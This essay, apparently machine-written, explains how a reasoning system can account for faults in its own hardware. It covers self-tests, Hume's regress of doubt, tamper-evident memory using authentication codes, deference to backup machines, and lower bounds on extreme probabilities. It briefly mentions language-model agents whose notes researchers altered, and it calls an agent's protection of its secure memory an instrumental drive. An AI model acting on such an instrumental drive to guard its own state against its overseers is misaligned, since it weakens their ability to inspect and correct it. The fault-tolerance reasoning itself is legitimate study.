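Demski answers the objection that no physical source is perfectly honest by arguing that the listener need only give perfect honesty some probability. Its beliefs conditional on honesty would then be impossible to compute. The argument does not apply to a listener that gives perfect honesty zero probability, an option Demski finds unappealing but admits he has no strong argument against. Assigning zero probability is easier to defend for an error log than for a mathematical speaker, since every entry in the log has some chance of being wrong.

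Even without the theorem, it can be infeasible to find the fault that produced a given log, although it is easy to simulate a fault and see what log it produces. Demski also says that the standard treatment of filtered evidence remains compelling in practice, and that he lacks a realistic example in which it fails. His result is a much greater obstacle to a complete model of the machine than to a small one, because a core system that considers only a few possible defects and a few detection rates can list every combination in a table.

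### A computer that checks itself

Even a small model of hardware failure has to run on the hardware it describes. Suppose a chip is defective with probability 0.001, and a self-test detects 90% of defects. If the chip passes, the probability of a defect falls to about 1 in 10,000. But the defect might also corrupt the test result. If it turns half of the failing results into passes, a defective chip passes 55% of the time, and the probability of a defect after a pass is about 1 in 1,800. This corruption weakens the test, but a pass is still evidence against a defect unless a defective chip always passes, in which case the probability stays at 1 in 1,000.

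The chip also carries out this calculation, so the result could be wrong too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, points out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would require a further argument at a higher level.

The philosopher David Hume described this regress in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Someone who adds up a column of figures may have made a mistake, so they should be less than certain of the total. Their estimate of how often they make mistakes could also be wrong, which adds a second doubt, and so on without end. Hume argued that each doubt weakens confidence in the original sum until none remains. If every level of doubt multiplied confidence by 0.99, confidence would fall to 37% after 100 levels and approach zero as more were added. Hume didn't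 think people actually lose all their beliefs this way, and he took this as a sign that belief doesn't depend on reasoning alone.

The usual reply is that being unsure of an estimate is no reason to lower it. Suppose the core system thinks a result is right with probability 99%, but that the true figure could equally well be 98% or 100%. The average is still 99%, so it should use that probability. Doubt about the estimate should lower it only if there is more reason to think it is too high than too low.

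Hume's multiplication also leaves out cases in which a faulty judgement happens to give the right answer. Suppose a faulty judgement on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A new 1% doubt then changes a probability p to 0.99p + 0.005, and repeated doubts move it towards 50% instead of zero. Each level can also add less doubt than the one before. If the doubts are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, confidence stays above 98.8% even under Hume's method.

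Doubt about an estimate still affects how the system should learn. Suppose one chip gets a calculation wrong at random in 1% of runs, while another has a 1% chance of a defect that makes it get the same calculation wrong every time. Before any test, the system should be 99% confident in either chip's result. After one confirmed error from each, it should still be 99% confident in the first chip's next result but have no confidence in the second's. A core system that stored only the 99% couldn't distinguish the two chips.

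None of this helps if the hardware is so faulty that it can't calculate an average. But real defects are often as narrow as the one in Facebook's faulty processor core, and a program running on that core might well have been able to reason correctly about its own errors. The system can prepare for worse defects while its hardware is probably sound, for example by regularly sending its logged readings to another machine, which would take over if the two machines' results differed.

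### Memory that the environment can change

A core system that recomputes its beliefs from a log needs that log to be intact. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) reports work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents whose environment can alter their memory. They studied whether such an agent could detect a change, mainly by looking for inconsistencies between its recorded history and its own logic. They concluded that an agent can't always be certain whether its memory has been modified.

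Suppose an agent always responds to the same history in the same way. It can then check each action in its log against what it would have done at that step. If the log records that it opened the relief valve after a reading of "low", and it would never do that, something has changed the record. But this check fails if someone altered both the reading and the action to match, or altered a reading that made no difference to the agent's actions, because the log then describes a history that could have happened. This is much like the position of the language-model agents that never recovered after researchers altered their notes before a reset.

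Hibbard considers it more realistic to suppose that an agent has a small secure memory, which its surroundings can neither read nor change, and a larger vulnerable one. The agent can keep a secret key in the secure memory and use it to calculate a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on both the key and the data, for each record in the vulnerable memory. Anyone who changes a record can recalculate an ordinary checksum, but without the key they would have to guess the new tag. A single guess at a 64-bit tag has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right.

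The tag shows that a record hasn't changed since the agent stored it, but the record might have been wrong from the start. Someone could also replace a new record with an old one and its valid tag, unless the agent includes the time or a serial number in the data it tags. The agent also now has a reason to protect its secure memory, whatever its other goals are. Hibbard counts protecting this memory as an instrumental action, one that an agent takes because it helps with its main goal.

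Orseau and Ring also built an environment in which any agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule always gets zero reward, while an agent that picks at random among four actions gets an average reward of one quarter. Hibbard compares this to a game in which players do better by being unpredictable.

Random choice could also be useful for checking memory. If the system checks its records at fixed times, a tamperer can restore the originals just before each check. If it instead has a 10% chance of checking at each step, it has an 88% chance of catching a change that lasts 20 steps.

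### Trusting the algorithm but not the computer

A system that reasons over a long period also has to decide how far to trust its own later conclusions. Demski discusses this for a logical inductor, which eventually trusts its future beliefs as determined by its mathematical definition. It doesn't give the same trust to whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, because something like a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation.

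The two things it distinguishes are "the probability that this algorithm assigns on day 1,000" and "the number in this computer's memory on day 1,000". The first is a mathematical fact, and the second is a physical one. They are nearly always equal, and the core system needs an observation model for the rare cases in which they differ. Suppose the memory contains 0.9, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault has replaced the correct value with an unrelated one. If the system would otherwise consider the claim 50% likely, it should now give it a probability of

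0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.8996.

The correction is negligible here, but it would be large for a stored value of 0.999999999.

Jeffrey's view leads to a similar distinction. In Demski's account, a radical probabilist trusts their future beliefs only when those beliefs come from a reasoning process they consider sound. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski admitted that it didn't, and called it the sensible interpretation of them. So a machine that follows Jeffrey also needs some way to tell whether a belief changed through sound reasoning or because of a flipped bit, and his rules don't provide one.

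Trust between machines is also limited. Demski says that two different logical inductors needn't trust each other on questions that their axioms leave undecided, even if one has run for far longer. He says they eventually have reason to trust each other on factual questions with enough feedback, but that claim relies on an unpublished theorem. Two machines that run the same algorithm on the same input, with every operation in the same order, should produce identical outputs, so any difference is evidence of a fault. If they run different algorithms, they may disagree without any fault, so the core system needs an estimate of how often that happens before it can attribute a disagreement to the hardware.

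### Deciding when to recheck or defer

One benefit of modelling its hardware is that a core system can use the estimated error rate to save its checks for the results that matter. If a result has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being wrong, checking it isn't worthwhile when an error would be as bad as having to run 1,000 checks, but it is when an error would be as bad as having to run a billion.

Both decisions would stay the same even if the estimated error rate were wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. This weakens the objection that the system could never learn an accurate model of its own faults.

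The model also helps the system choose which check to run, since re-running a computation on the same chip is of little use if the chip probably has a permanent defect.

A system that estimates whether its own hardware is working can also decide when to defer to a backup. Suppose the core system's decisions are right 99.9% of the time if its model of the hardware is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't, while a simpler backup is right 95% of the time. At first, the core system assigns a probability of 0.999 to its model being sound. Its expected accuracy is then about 99.85%, so it has no reason to defer. After the ten comparisons with another machine, two of which didn't match, that probability falls to about one half. Its expected accuracy is now only about 75%, so it should hand the decision to the backup. A voter at a lower level could have detected the same two mismatches, but it would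 have had no information about the decision or the quality of the backup.

### A floor under extreme probabilities

The correction for possible error matters most when a calculation gives a probability very close to 0 or 1. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated is the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

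P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

The same formula applies to a core system's calculations. Suppose it calculates a risk of one in a billion, and the calculation is wrong once in a million times. The result depends on how likely the event would be if the calculation were wrong:

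| Risk if the calculation is wrong | Overall risk when the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹ | Overall risk when the calculated risk is 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, the overall risk is 500 times the calculated risk, and it would be almost the same if the calculated risk were a million times smaller. The overall risk can't go below the second term in the formula, even if the calculated risk is exactly zero.

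If a calculated risk is one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily have made the risk too high. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts an incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model has a bug, the forecaster should return to what they would have believed without the model, which might be about 50%.

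The same essay explains why this doesn't apply to a lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning was one in a billion before anyone built a model, and a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. If a core system gave every proposition a probability of at least one in a million, the expected number of winners in this lottery would be 1,000. The system therefore has to estimate how likely a proposition would be if its calculation were wrong, rather than round up every small probability.

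An argument can lower a probability only so far, because the argument itself might be wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. Some people had put the risk at around 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays had produced similar collisions many times without disaster. But black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while those made in the collider might not. Physicists later reached the same conclusion by a more complicated argument involving white dwarf stars. Someone who was 99% sure that the simple argument was sound could use it to reduce their estimate of the risk by a factor of about 100, but not by a factor of 10²⁰.

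A second, independent argument lowers the floor, because both arguments would have to be flawed for the result to be wrong. If two machines each have a one-in-a-million chance of making the same error, and those errors are independent, both will make it once in a trillion calculations. If 1% of the errors have a shared cause, both will make it about once in 100 million calculations. In that case, for an event with a 50% chance if the calculation is wrong, the second machine lowers the floor from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

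The correction is worthwhile only when the calculated probability is extreme and the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a probability of 10% to 10.001%, which hardly ever matters. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

Hardware is also likely to be a minor source of the doubt. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because of a wrong theory, a wrong model or a wrong calculation. The last category includes hardware errors, programming mistakes and human slips. They cite the Pentium flaw of 1993, which affected 3 to 5 million processors, and a bug in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years. Based on error rates in hospital drug doses, they think it is not unreasonable to assume that a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake in each simple calculation.

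Suppose the theory behind a calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the model 1 in 100 and the hardware 1 in 1,000,000. If the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when any of these fails, its probability is at least about 11 in a million. Perfect hardware would lower that minimum by less than one part in 10,000, while halving the chance of a wrong model would lower it to about 6 in a million.
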